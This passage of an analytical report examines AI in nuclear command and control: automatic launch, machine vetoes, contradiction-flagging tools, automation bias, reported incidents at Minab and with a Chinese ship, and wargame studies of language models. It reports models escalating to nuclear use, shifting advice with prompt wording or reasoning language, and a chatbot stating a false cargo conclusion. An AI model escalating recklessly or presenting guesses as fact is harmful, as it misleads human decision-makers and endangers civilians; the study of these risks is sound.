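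Schwartz and Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026) that these results give a state like Russia a reason to consider automated launch for aggression as well as defence. They call the effects of 9 to 13 percentage points meaningful but modest. They add that a real government would struggle to prove it had activated such a system, because showing the code to an enemy could reveal a weakness. The surveys avoided this problem by having intelligence agencies confirm the threat.

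They think a doubtful claim might still work if the enemy saw a reasonable chance that it was true. If so, a government could make the claim without building the machine. The experiments therefore provide stronger evidence that states may threaten automatic launch than that they would benefit from installing it. The experiments also do not test Lowther and McGiffin's main argument, which concerns deterring a nuclear attack on the United States rather than shielding an invasion.

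### The risks of automatic launch

A reply to Lowther and McGiffin in War on the Rocks called their proposal "a recipe for disaster" and said they expected too much from future automation. Part of the problem is that software can process a reading faster than a person can, but it cannot make the next reading arrive sooner. In the invented 03:00 warning, the radar could not have detected the missiles before 03:15, so a machine that launched at 03:05 would be acting on satellite data alone.

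Petrov also used his own knowledge of how a war might begin, whereas a machine depends on the rules and data that people give it. VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike, shows how this dependence can cause harm. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, and its bias contributed to the nuclear scare during the Able Archer exercise in 1983. People still had to decide whether to launch weapons in response to VRYAN's output.

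A simple comparison shows how reliable an automatic launcher would have to be. Let *a* be the yearly chance of a surprise nuclear attack without the machine, *r* the fraction of those attacks that the machine would deter, and *e* the yearly chance that it would launch by mistake. If the two wars would be equally bad, the machine reduces the total risk only when

*ra* > *e*

Suppose that *a* is 1 in 1,000 and that the machine would deter half of the attacks. It would then have to launch by mistake less than once in 2,000 years. A machine that launched by mistake once every 2,000 years on average would have about a 5% chance of running for 6,000 years without doing so. Engineers would therefore need about 6,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch to be 95% confident that the machine was good enough.

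They could simulate those years faster, but a simulation contains only the failures its designers have thought of. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* quotes a standard for such systems that requires "realistic system developmental and operational test and evaluation". A realistic test of an automatic launcher would need a nuclear crisis and, for a system like Perimeter, also a nuclear explosion at home.

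Hacking adds a risk that no past failure rate can measure. A government or terrorist group might feed the launcher false data to start a war between two of its enemies, or disable it before an attack. Disconnecting the system from the internet would help but not be enough. Schwartz and Horowitz point to Stuxnet, the American and Israeli cyberattack that damaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz even though it was offline.

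Nobody could reverse a mistaken launch. By contrast, the American stock market recovered from the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars in minutes. A human override would make a mistaken launch less likely, but it would also restore the human choice that automation was supposed to remove. The second public survey suggests that a state with an override might keep some of the credibility that automation adds to its threats, but it is less clear that the state would keep the power to make others back down.

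A state that fears losing its leaders can prepare for that loss without giving a machine launch authority. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to other people in some circumstances. An officer with that authority might launch without good reason, but might also doubt a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz prefer stronger second-strike forces, which reduce the need to automate for defence.

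AI Frontiers considers the danger remote because political leaders, and authoritarian ones above all, would never give up such a decision. It cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. Horowitz and colleagues identify a possible exception. A regime that fears a coup might automate its nuclear forces to keep its authority, because a few trusted people could then control them without relying on the officer corps.

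### Whether a veto fails safely

A machine that can only stop a launch looks much safer than one that can launch missiles, because wrongly blocking an order launches nothing. If a president had believed the attack on the warning screens in November 1979 was real and ordered retaliation, a veto that checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, would have prevented a nuclear war. A leader who thinks a mistaken retaliation is twenty times as bad as a missed attack might accept many wrongly blocked orders for that protection.

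Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use and never work otherwise, which specialists call the always/never requirement. Each additional lock helps with "never" but adds a part that could fail when the order is genuine. A veto is such a lock, so it fails safely only if a state cares about "never" alone. American doctrine, as Shanahan notes, requires nuclear command and control to be assured, timely, secure, survivable and enduring, and most of those qualities serve "always".

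"Always" matters even if nobody ever gives the order, because it affects what an enemy expects. Suppose that an attacker would gain *G* from a strike that brought no retaliation and lose *L* if retaliation came. Let *s* be the attacker's estimate of the chance that none would come. A strike has a positive expected value for the attacker when

*sG* > (1 − *s*)*L*

which rearranges to

*s* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

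If *L* is 99 times *G*, the attacker needs to be more than 99% sure of escaping retaliation. A veto that blocked one genuine order in a hundred at random would raise *s* by only about one percentage point, which would make little difference. An attacker who could reliably trigger the veto could raise *s* to nearly 100%. The average error rate, which engineers might estimate from tests, is a poor guide to the effect on deterrence because an attacker would look for the conditions under which the veto always engaged.

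A veto based on contradictions would be especially easy to exploit. In the invented example, the machine suspended a launch order while a satellite and a radar disagreed. An attacker who could make the radar report an empty sky would create that disagreement during a real attack, and the machine would hold back retaliation while the missiles were on their way. Even without deception, an attack that damaged some sensors before others could also produce such a disagreement. If the machine could only flag contradictions, a false radar report might still confuse the leader, but the order could go out.

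The required confidence also falls in a crisis. The calculation assumes that the alternative to a strike is peace, but an attacker that expected to be hit first would face a far worse alternative. Wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), which Schwartz and Horowitz summarise, suggest how people might use such a vulnerability. The players included military officers, government officials and academics from around the world. Many who could exploit a cyber vulnerability in their opponent's nuclear command did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. These figures alone do not show that the exploit caused the attacks, but they are a reason not to add another vulnerability to the system.

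The country with the veto might also feel pressure to act early, because a leader who expected the machine to block orders once the sensors began to fail would have a reason to launch while the sensors still agreed. Commanders might demand a bypass, which would give an unauthorised person another route to the weapons and so weaken the "never" safeguard as well.

A veto also moves authority from the leader to whoever sets its rules. Voters and Congress can hold an American president to account for ordering a nuclear strike. A veto would let officials and engineers overrule that order through a threshold they had chosen years earlier, without knowing the circumstances. Anyone who could secretly change the threshold could disable the country's deterrent.

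Existing code locks can also block a launch, but they raise this problem less. A locked weapon will not arm without the correct code, which the leader's chain of command controls, so the lock tests whether an order is authentic. An AI veto would instead test whether the order was justified, a judgement the law assigns to the leader.

### A second check on the person at the top

Rejecting a machine veto leaves the original worry unanswered, since a single leader might be deceived, confused or reckless. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, a study for the research group Forethought, describes three kinds of safeguard that nuclear states have developed:

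- **Integrity of command** means that forces act only on genuine orders, for example through cryptographic authentication.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force anyone can control by compromising one part of the command network.
- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself, by requiring more than one party to agree or by allowing subordinates to refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

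Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control, and to resist soundness, because it constrains them. American nuclear procedure fits that pattern. Delegation Risk Framework's *Nuclear Launch Authority* describes a two-person rule for missile crews, submarines and bombers, but sole authority for the President. Two people in a launch centre can stop either one from acting alone and can confirm that an order is genuine, but they have little information about whether it is wise.

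Senior officers provide a less formal check. *Head of US nuke operations would push back on illegal launch order* (Insinna, 2017) reports that Gen. John Hyten, then head of STRATCOM, said he would offer the President alternatives to an illegal nuclear strike. This is a check on legality, so it might not stop a lawful but mistaken order. It also depends on one officer's willingness to object under extreme pressure.

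The case for a stronger check is therefore good, but that does not mean a machine should provide it. A machine veto would improve soundness but weaken containment, because one compromised program could stop the entire nuclear force. It would also face the political obstacle that Torges describes. A president who refused to share authority with another person would probably insist on being able to switch the machine off, in which case its veto would not constrain the president.

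A machine veto meant to prevent a reckless nuclear strike when no attack is under way could fail in two ways. If the machine blocked any launch unless sensors had reported incoming missiles, an enemy could prevent retaliation by blinding the sensors. A false alarm would also remove the protection when a frightened leader most needed it.

A human check could address the same danger with less risk to deterrence. For example, a country could require a second official to agree to any nuclear launch ordered before a nuclear weapon had exploded on its territory. After an explosion, one authorised person could order retaliation alone. The second official could ask the leader for reasons, consider facts that no programmer had foreseen, and answer for the decision afterwards.

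This rule also has drawbacks. An enemy might kill the second official or cut their communications, so the government would need several alternates. A state that relied on launch on warning would have to get two people to agree within minutes. A tool that only flags contradictions could show both officials the same ones and leave the decision to them.

### Delays, forces that can wait, and conventional weapons

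A short delay is easier to defend than a veto because the leader's order eventually goes through. That holds only if the delay has a fixed length, happens once per order and ends automatically even if the machine fails. Otherwise an enemy could turn the delay into a veto by triggering it repeatedly.

Even a strict two-minute limit would use a fifth of an American president's ten minutes and, on Postol's estimate, about a quarter of Russia's radar warning. For a state that plans to launch its silo-based missiles on warning, that delay could determine whether the missiles survive. The objection is much weaker when a leader orders a nuclear strike and no missiles are incoming. A government could impose a waiting period on such orders as a fixed rule, without needing an AI to judge when it should apply.

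A state with secure submarines can also tolerate a delay after a warning. But secure submarines do not make a permanent veto acceptable, because they could not retaliate if a single fault or hack caused the machine to block the order to fire indefinitely.

For conventional weapons, "always" is usually less demanding. People may die if a missile fails to fire, but an enemy would rarely start a war because one launcher had a software veto. Engineers can also test many conventional systems in realistic conditions and learn from repeated use. A ship's software might reasonably hold fire for a few seconds if the target was broadcasting a civilian airliner's signal, as long as the captain could override it. That might help prevent another shootdown like the one by the Vincennes. But an attacker could imitate the signal, and the deaths on the Stark show the danger of holding fire against a real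 threat.

Giving a machine authority to fire is less risky with conventional drones than with nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz accept more autonomy in such drones, with safeguards, partly because it makes them less vulnerable to electronic warfare and partly because each drone can do far less damage.

That reasoning applies to individual weapons more than to a whole conventional force. Torges describes how drones are replacing human pilots who could have questioned or refused an order. If automation continued up the chain of command, one person or program could control enough weapons to seize a country. Machines that refused plainly illegal orders might then replace the safeguard lost with the human crews. Designers would have to keep the grounds for refusal narrow and avoid giving every machine the same vulnerability, or an enemy could disarm the force by triggering refusals.

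## How a flag changes the decision of the person who reads it

The main objection to a tool that can only flag contradictions is that barring it from firing a weapon, holding back an order or advising a leader may limit its influence less than it seems to. An officer who trusts the tool may treat a flag as a final judgment and the absence of flags as reassurance, so the tool would influence the decision despite having no formal authority. An officer who has learned to distrust it may dismiss an important flag. The same tool could cause both problems, with different officers or at different times.

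### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways people trust an alarm. *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, a US Army Research Laboratory study, gives his definitions. Compliance means acting because an alert has appeared, and reliance means taking no precautions because none has.

A duty officer complies with a flag by checking the readings it names. An officer who sees "Satellite A and Radar B disagree" and immediately concludes "false alarm" complies excessively, because the flag identifies a conflict without explaining its cause. The officer relies on the tool by leaving readings unchecked when it raises no flag.

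Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a machine's errors or to miss problems that the machine fails to mention. Students in Skitka's experiment relied too much on their automated monitor and missed events that it failed to mention. The monitor also gave instructions, which may have encouraged the students to stop watching their gauges, so a tool that only flags problems might cause less reliance.

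Meyer expected false alerts to reduce one kind of trust, compliance, and missed events to reduce another, reliance. According to the Army study, Dixon and Wickens (2006) found roughly that pattern, but Dixon and colleagues (2007) found that false alerts damaged both. Compared with misses, false alerts also did more harm to people's performance on the automated task and at least as much harm to their other work.

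Relying less on the tool could be useful in a warning centre, because officers who doubt that it catches every contradiction keep checking the sensors. But that takes attention away from other work. If the 2007 result holds there, designing the tool to miss very little, and so to raise many needless flags, will make officers slower to act on flags and give them more checking to do when there is no flag.

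### When most flags are needless

Serious contradictions are rare, so even an accurate tool can produce mostly needless flags. In an invented example, 2 of every 1,000 messages contain a serious contradiction, and the tool catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 998. On average, it produces 1.9 useful flags and 49.9 needless ones per 1,000 messages, so an officer has to read about 26 needless flags for each useful one.

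If engineers cut the rate of wrong flags to 0.1% and the tool still caught 95% of serious contradictions, it would produce 1.9 useful flags and about one wrong one, so about 66% of its flags would matter. That would require better software or better data. Engineers could also reduce wrong flags by setting the existing tool to flag only when there is more evidence, but it would then miss more of the serious contradictions.

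The size of that loss depends on how well the tool separates serious contradictions from harmless messages. Suppose the tool gives every message a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of harmless messages and serious contradictions form two separate bell curves of the same width. For the original tool, the centres of these curves are about 3.3 standard deviations apart. If engineers raise the threshold until the tool flags only 0.1% of harmless messages, it flags only about 58% of serious contradictions. The table shows the results for 100,000 messages, of which 200 contain a serious contradiction.

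| | Original tool | Same tool, higher threshold | Same tool, highest threshold | Better tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Serious contradictions caught | 95% | 83% | 58% | 95% |
| Total flags | 5,180 | 1,164 | 216 | 290 |
| Share of flags that matter | 4% | 14% | 54% | 66% |
| Serious contradictions missed | 10 | 34 | 84 | 10 |

At the highest threshold, an officer would see one twenty-fourth as many flags as with the original tool, and more than half of them would point to serious contradictions, but the tool would miss 84 serious contradictions instead of 10. Real scores may not follow bell curves, so the increase in misses could be larger or smaller.

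The threshold also changes how much the absence of a flag should reassure the officer. Before the tool checks a message, there is a 1 in 500 chance that the message contains a serious contradiction. If the original tool does not flag it, that chance falls to about 1 in 9,500. At the highest threshold, the chance falls only to about 1 in 1,200. If the tool has lost the data feed and checked nothing, the chance is still 1 in 500. The officer sees no flag in all three cases and could easily feel equally safe in each.

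Designers have no simple rule for how many needless flags are too many. The Army study cites a review by Wickens and Dixon (2005), which found that automation less than about 70% reliable was worse than none. But reliability can be measured in different ways. The original tool handles 95% of messages correctly, even though 96% of its flags are needless. Wickens and his colleagues also studied people monitoring drone controls, where faults are far more common than serious contradictions would be in this example.

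Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in everyday hospital work. Many overrides were probably correct, because the alerts often did not matter for the particular patient. But clinicians may become habituated, so that after correctly dismissing a hundred alerts they dismiss the next one without reading it.

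Flags can overload a reader within a minute, whereas habituation develops over weeks. Suppose a tool compares the clocks of 20 sensors and flags every pair that disagrees. If one clock drifts, the tool produces 19 flags about a single fault. The twentieth flag could be about a missing radar track. Software could combine the clock flags into one notice that names all 20 clocks, so a leader who has ten minutes to decide would have two flags to consider instead of 20.

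### Who defers to a machine

People also differ in how readily they defer to AI. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After a first answer, some received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system, which the researchers described as either more or less thoroughly tested. Participants could then change their answers.

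People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its suggestions. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. People's choices also depended on their general trust in AI, the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be.

This may mean that a short introductory course could do harm by moving officers from mild distrust of AI to too much trust. However, Horowitz and Kahn measured participants' existing knowledge of AI and did not vary it, so some other trait of the more knowledgeable participants might explain the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, and the AI gave them an answer to copy. A flag gives no such answer, which should make copying harder, but an officer can still jump to a conclusion about which reading is wrong. Experiments with simulated nuclear crises are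 closer to the decision at issue.

### Steering through selection and wording

What a tool flags can influence a decision, even if every flag is accurate. In the Army study's first experiment, a vibrating belt showed gunners in a simulated tank where hostile targets were, but they had to find neutral targets without cues. That may suit a gunner who has to react to threats, but a warning officer needs to notice evidence both for and against an attack. *Target Cueing in Visual Search* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1999) found that cues helped military personnel find the targets they expected but drew their attention away from unexpected ones.

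An evenly applied check can also lead its reader to favor one conclusion, because contradictions may be more common in some situations than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool raises a flag in 60% of false alarms and 20% of real attacks. An officer who initially thought the two equally likely could correctly conclude from the flag alone that the chance of a false alarm was 75%. But an enemy could plant contradictions around a real attack, so the officer should read the conflicting items and ask what could have caused the conflict before drawing that conclusion.

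Wording can favour one side more subtly. "Satellite A reports five missiles that Radar B does not confirm" casts doubt on the satellite. "Radar B fails to show five missiles that Satellite A has detected" describes the same readings but casts doubt on the radar. A fixed template that lists readings in order of time and uses the same verb for each would remove most of that difference.

Braun and Silver (1995), in *Interaction of Signal Word and Colour on Warning Labels*, found that people judged a hazard to be greater when the warning was in red than in other colours. Consumer labels are very different from nuclear warnings, but the result supports giving all flags the same colour.

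### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises an 18 September CNN report that cited four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's manifest into an AI chatbot. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme.

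The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

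In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Keating considers this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public account does not include what the analyst checked or how officials came to doubt the report. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, whereas Schuler attributes it to the chatbot. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that even before AI existed, bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

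The chatbot stated a conclusion about the cargo, which a flag-only tool would not do. The familiar format of the report apparently made the chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence. People could trust a flag too much in the same way if someone copied it into a briefing without the readings behind it. People stopped the boarding by going back to the original intelligence, which they could do only because it was still available and the aircraft had not yet reached the point of no return.

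A flag-only tool might have compared the report's claim with the manifest and, if the two named different cargoes, shown them side by side. But the accounts do not describe what the manifest contained. If the manifest was vague, or if the analyst's report was the only document that described the cargo, the tool would have had nothing to flag.

### Ignored warnings before the Minab strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with help from Palantir's Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command and intelligence platform.

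The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to the school. Yuan (2026), *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, a report from China's state news agency, relays CNN's reporting on what went wrong. A satellite image from 2013 showed the base and the school on one site. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. An image from December 2025 apparently showed people playing in the schoolyard.

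According to CNN's sources, two American target databases flagged information about Iranian targets that needed updating before use. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets quickly, so analysts first updated those that posed the most direct threat to American forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Senior commanders set the warnings aside to save time, and the attack began with some target records a decade out of date.

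If this account is right, Minab supports half of the objection, that a tool without authority may be too weak to matter. The databases gave a warning that a record needed updating, but it did not stop the strike. A flag could have been more specific, placing the description of a military site beside the image of people in the schoolyard.

Nobody can tell from the public evidence whether a flag would have prevented the strike. The software would have needed the later images and the ability to interpret them. Someone would have had to notice the flag among those for a thousand other targets. Commanders reportedly ignored a general warning, and they could have ignored a specific one too.

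The role of AI is uncertain too. O'Connor summarises press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that a Pentagon investigation found AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The reported failures could have occurred with any system that used the same old records, although faster target selection may have left people less time to catch them.

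The Pentagon had still not released its findings on 26 November, although members of Congress had demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that investigators sent the findings in April to Central Command, which runs American operations in the region. CNN's sources said the command had let only a handful of officers see them, and that nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that usually follows such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that review, and that the failures went back years and needed further examination.

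The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Keating adds that Palantir has upgraded Maven to recheck its underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This recheck resembles a consistency check, but the system that performs it also recommends targets. Neither account gives results showing whether the changes work.

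Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged. He warned that AI that merely copies existing military tasks could speed up such errors. He also thinks militaries must assess the effects of operations that involve AI to know whether their tools are helping. For a flag-only tool, that would mean recording what officers did after each flag and whether the contradiction was real.

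### Remedies in display and training

Designers can counter selective flagging by applying the same tests to evidence for and against an attack. For example, they could test the tool with a satellite launch report that has no matching radar track, then with a radar track that has no matching satellite report. The tool should flag both if they are equally unlikely. The two kinds of flag need not be equally common in practice, because one kind of sensor may fail more often. Little direct evidence supports this remedy, because the TADMUS researchers did not separately test their panel of evidence for and against a threat.

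Showing the conflicting items has better support. Jain and colleagues found quoted evidence safer than an AI's verdict in uncertain cases, and officials uncovered the error about the Chinese ship by examining the underlying intelligence. But people can look at evidence without taking it in, as Manzey and colleagues suspected of the misled students in their study. A flag should therefore show the few lines or readings that conflict, so that the officer does not have to search for them, and link to the full records.

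A flag could also state what the tool did not check, for example "Not compared: Radar C, no data since 02:51." *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes a related experiment with 30 instructor pilots in an icing simulator. All of them knew how reliable their decision aid was overall, and half also saw its confidence as it changed. The pilots who saw the changing confidence had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that was not working.

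That experiment tested confidence in an answer, not gaps in coverage, so it supports this remedy only indirectly. Judging by Minab, a notice that data are out of date may have little effect when it applies to many targets and commanders are in a hurry. Designers could reserve the line for gaps that affect the readings in question and leave other missing feeds to a separate monitor.

Officers could also be required to record their own judgement before they see a flag. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including one that required their own answer first. With 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so officers might press for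 the requirement to be removed.

Recording a judgement first can also make people cling to it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with AI assistance. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. This is a particular concern for flags, because air-defence crews already tend to explain away data that conflict with their first impression. The step also takes time, so it suits the review of a war plan or target list days in advance better than a missile warning, where waiting for an officer to type an answer before showing the flag could use up part of the few minutes available.

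Training can include deliberate failures of the tool. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to use a diagnostic aid and exposed some of them to its rare failures during training. Those people later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, but the training did not reliably stop people from following a wrong diagnosis. Drills for a flag-only tool should include both needless flags and serious contradictions that the tool misses. Practice with needless flags alone would teach officers to dismiss flags and would not prepare them for a real error that the tool fails to flag.

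The drills would also need to run on a separate copy of the warning system to keep their data off live displays, where data from a simulated attack appeared at NORAD in 1979.

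## Tests in simulated nuclear crises

Simulated crises are the nearest substitute for evidence about real nuclear decisions. In most of the recent tests, language models played national leaders without human participants. A few studies have given people an AI adviser during a simulated crisis. No known published trial has tested a flag-only tool in a simulated nuclear crisis, so the evidence on flags is indirect.

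### AI as the decision-maker

Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, cites a 2021 study that found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested five language models in a simulated conflict. In each game, one model controlled eight countries for 14 days and chose from 27 actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Also in 2024, *Human vs. Machine*, by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

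*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of the newer tests. In 21 games totalling 329 turns, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

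At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which targets the enemy's homeland. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases came from a rule that simulated accidents by replacing some nuclear-level choices with more extreme ones. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and the rule turned both into all-out war.

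GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when a game had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its games against the other models, and its median peak escalation was 175 on a scale of 1,000, about the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median rose to 900 and it won six of eight games. Payne points out that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a nuclear warning always comes with a deadline, and a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises might have thought it too passive.

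One game also shows that a decision-maker can notice a contradiction and draw the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-5.2 had repeatedly announced stronger actions than it took. On the last turn, Gemini noted this pattern in its written reasoning and predicted that GPT-5.2 would avoid nuclear weapons and mobilise its conventional forces. GPT-5.2 instead chose the nuclear campaign that the accident rule then made worse. Gemini had already noticed the contradiction, so a flag pointing it out would have added no new information.

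In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country that the model advised, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its escalation answers, but the share that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

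*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a smaller test by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. AI players acted for two nuclear-armed countries with a long-running border dispute. In the first version of the game, the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one country received additional tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, the analysts told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

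### Why the rates differ so widely

League and Dawson suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than any tendency in the models. They ran each version only a few times and did not name the model. Their players could also write any move, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered. Comparing their results with other tests gives their suspicion some support.

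| Test | What the AI had to do | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Defeat a rival, choosing from a list of actions | Tactical use in 95% of 21 games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions, with no winner | Under 2% of each model's escalation answers |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Pursue aims of its own, with free choice of moves | None, apart from demonstrations |
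| League and Dawson, third version | One side had to settle the dispute on its own terms | Nuclear weapons used |

Choosing from a list of actions is probably not enough to make models use nuclear weapons often, because the models in the benchmark also chose from a list and almost never picked nuclear use. Payne's rules, by contrast, rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further on a turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap in escalation, and a large enough lead won the game. In some scenarios, models were also told that their opportunity might not come again. Models that escalated may therefore have been playing well under those rules.

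However, the tests also used different models. Payne's games lasted many turns, so each side could react to the other, while each benchmark question stood alone. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary from a British defence institute, describes AI simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining. Its author reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises with people.

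League and Dawson propose a small experiment to find the cause. Researchers would keep the scenario and model version fixed while varying whether the game sets the players' goals and whether the players choose from a list. A few hundred runs might be enough. Running the same model a thousand times would measure its bias precisely but would not remove it, so League and Dawson also want researchers to compare models with each other, with human players and with calculated best strategies.

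Even if objectives cause most of the escalation, the case against giving a machine launch authority is not much weaker. Somebody would still have to give the machine an objective, and a real government might ask it to "settle the dispute on our terms". Few people propose giving a language model that authority. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that models already advise human strategists. The more practical question is how far anyone could rely on that advice.

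### Advice that changes with the wording

Jensen and colleagues found that models often changed their advice when asked the same question again. All five answers matched for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42% of prompts and Gemini for 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

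Advice also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all models, the rate of nuclear threats or use was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since nuclear states have different doctrines, and the models sometimes cited a country's real policy. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by about 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM, but had no significant effect on the other five models.

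The language in which a model reasons can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt said the country's leaders expected to win, and it did not mention civilians or morality. In one scenario, the country was already winning comfortably and had no need to launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese.

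Touchent then kept the English prompt but added an instruction to reason in a particular language. The model recommended a launch in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. The rest of the prompt was identical, so a poor translation cannot explain the gap. The seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English also more than doubled the rate of launch recommendations from the original 40%. Five other models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language, so changing the prompt will not always produce restraint.

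Elbaum and Panter take a more hopeful view of this sensitivity and conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They reran part of Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to make it safe. Asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut its average escalation score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76, and ended its use of nuclear weapons. The request added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. Making the model's choices less random cut the score by up to 48%.

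Their results show that users can make a model less aggressive. But the score measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims or defended themselves. If fewer than 50 words can change the advice this much, whoever writes them has a large influence on what the leader hears. A government could choose the words openly and test them, but it would then be building its own view of acceptable risk into the adviser, which is the problem described in the argument from values.

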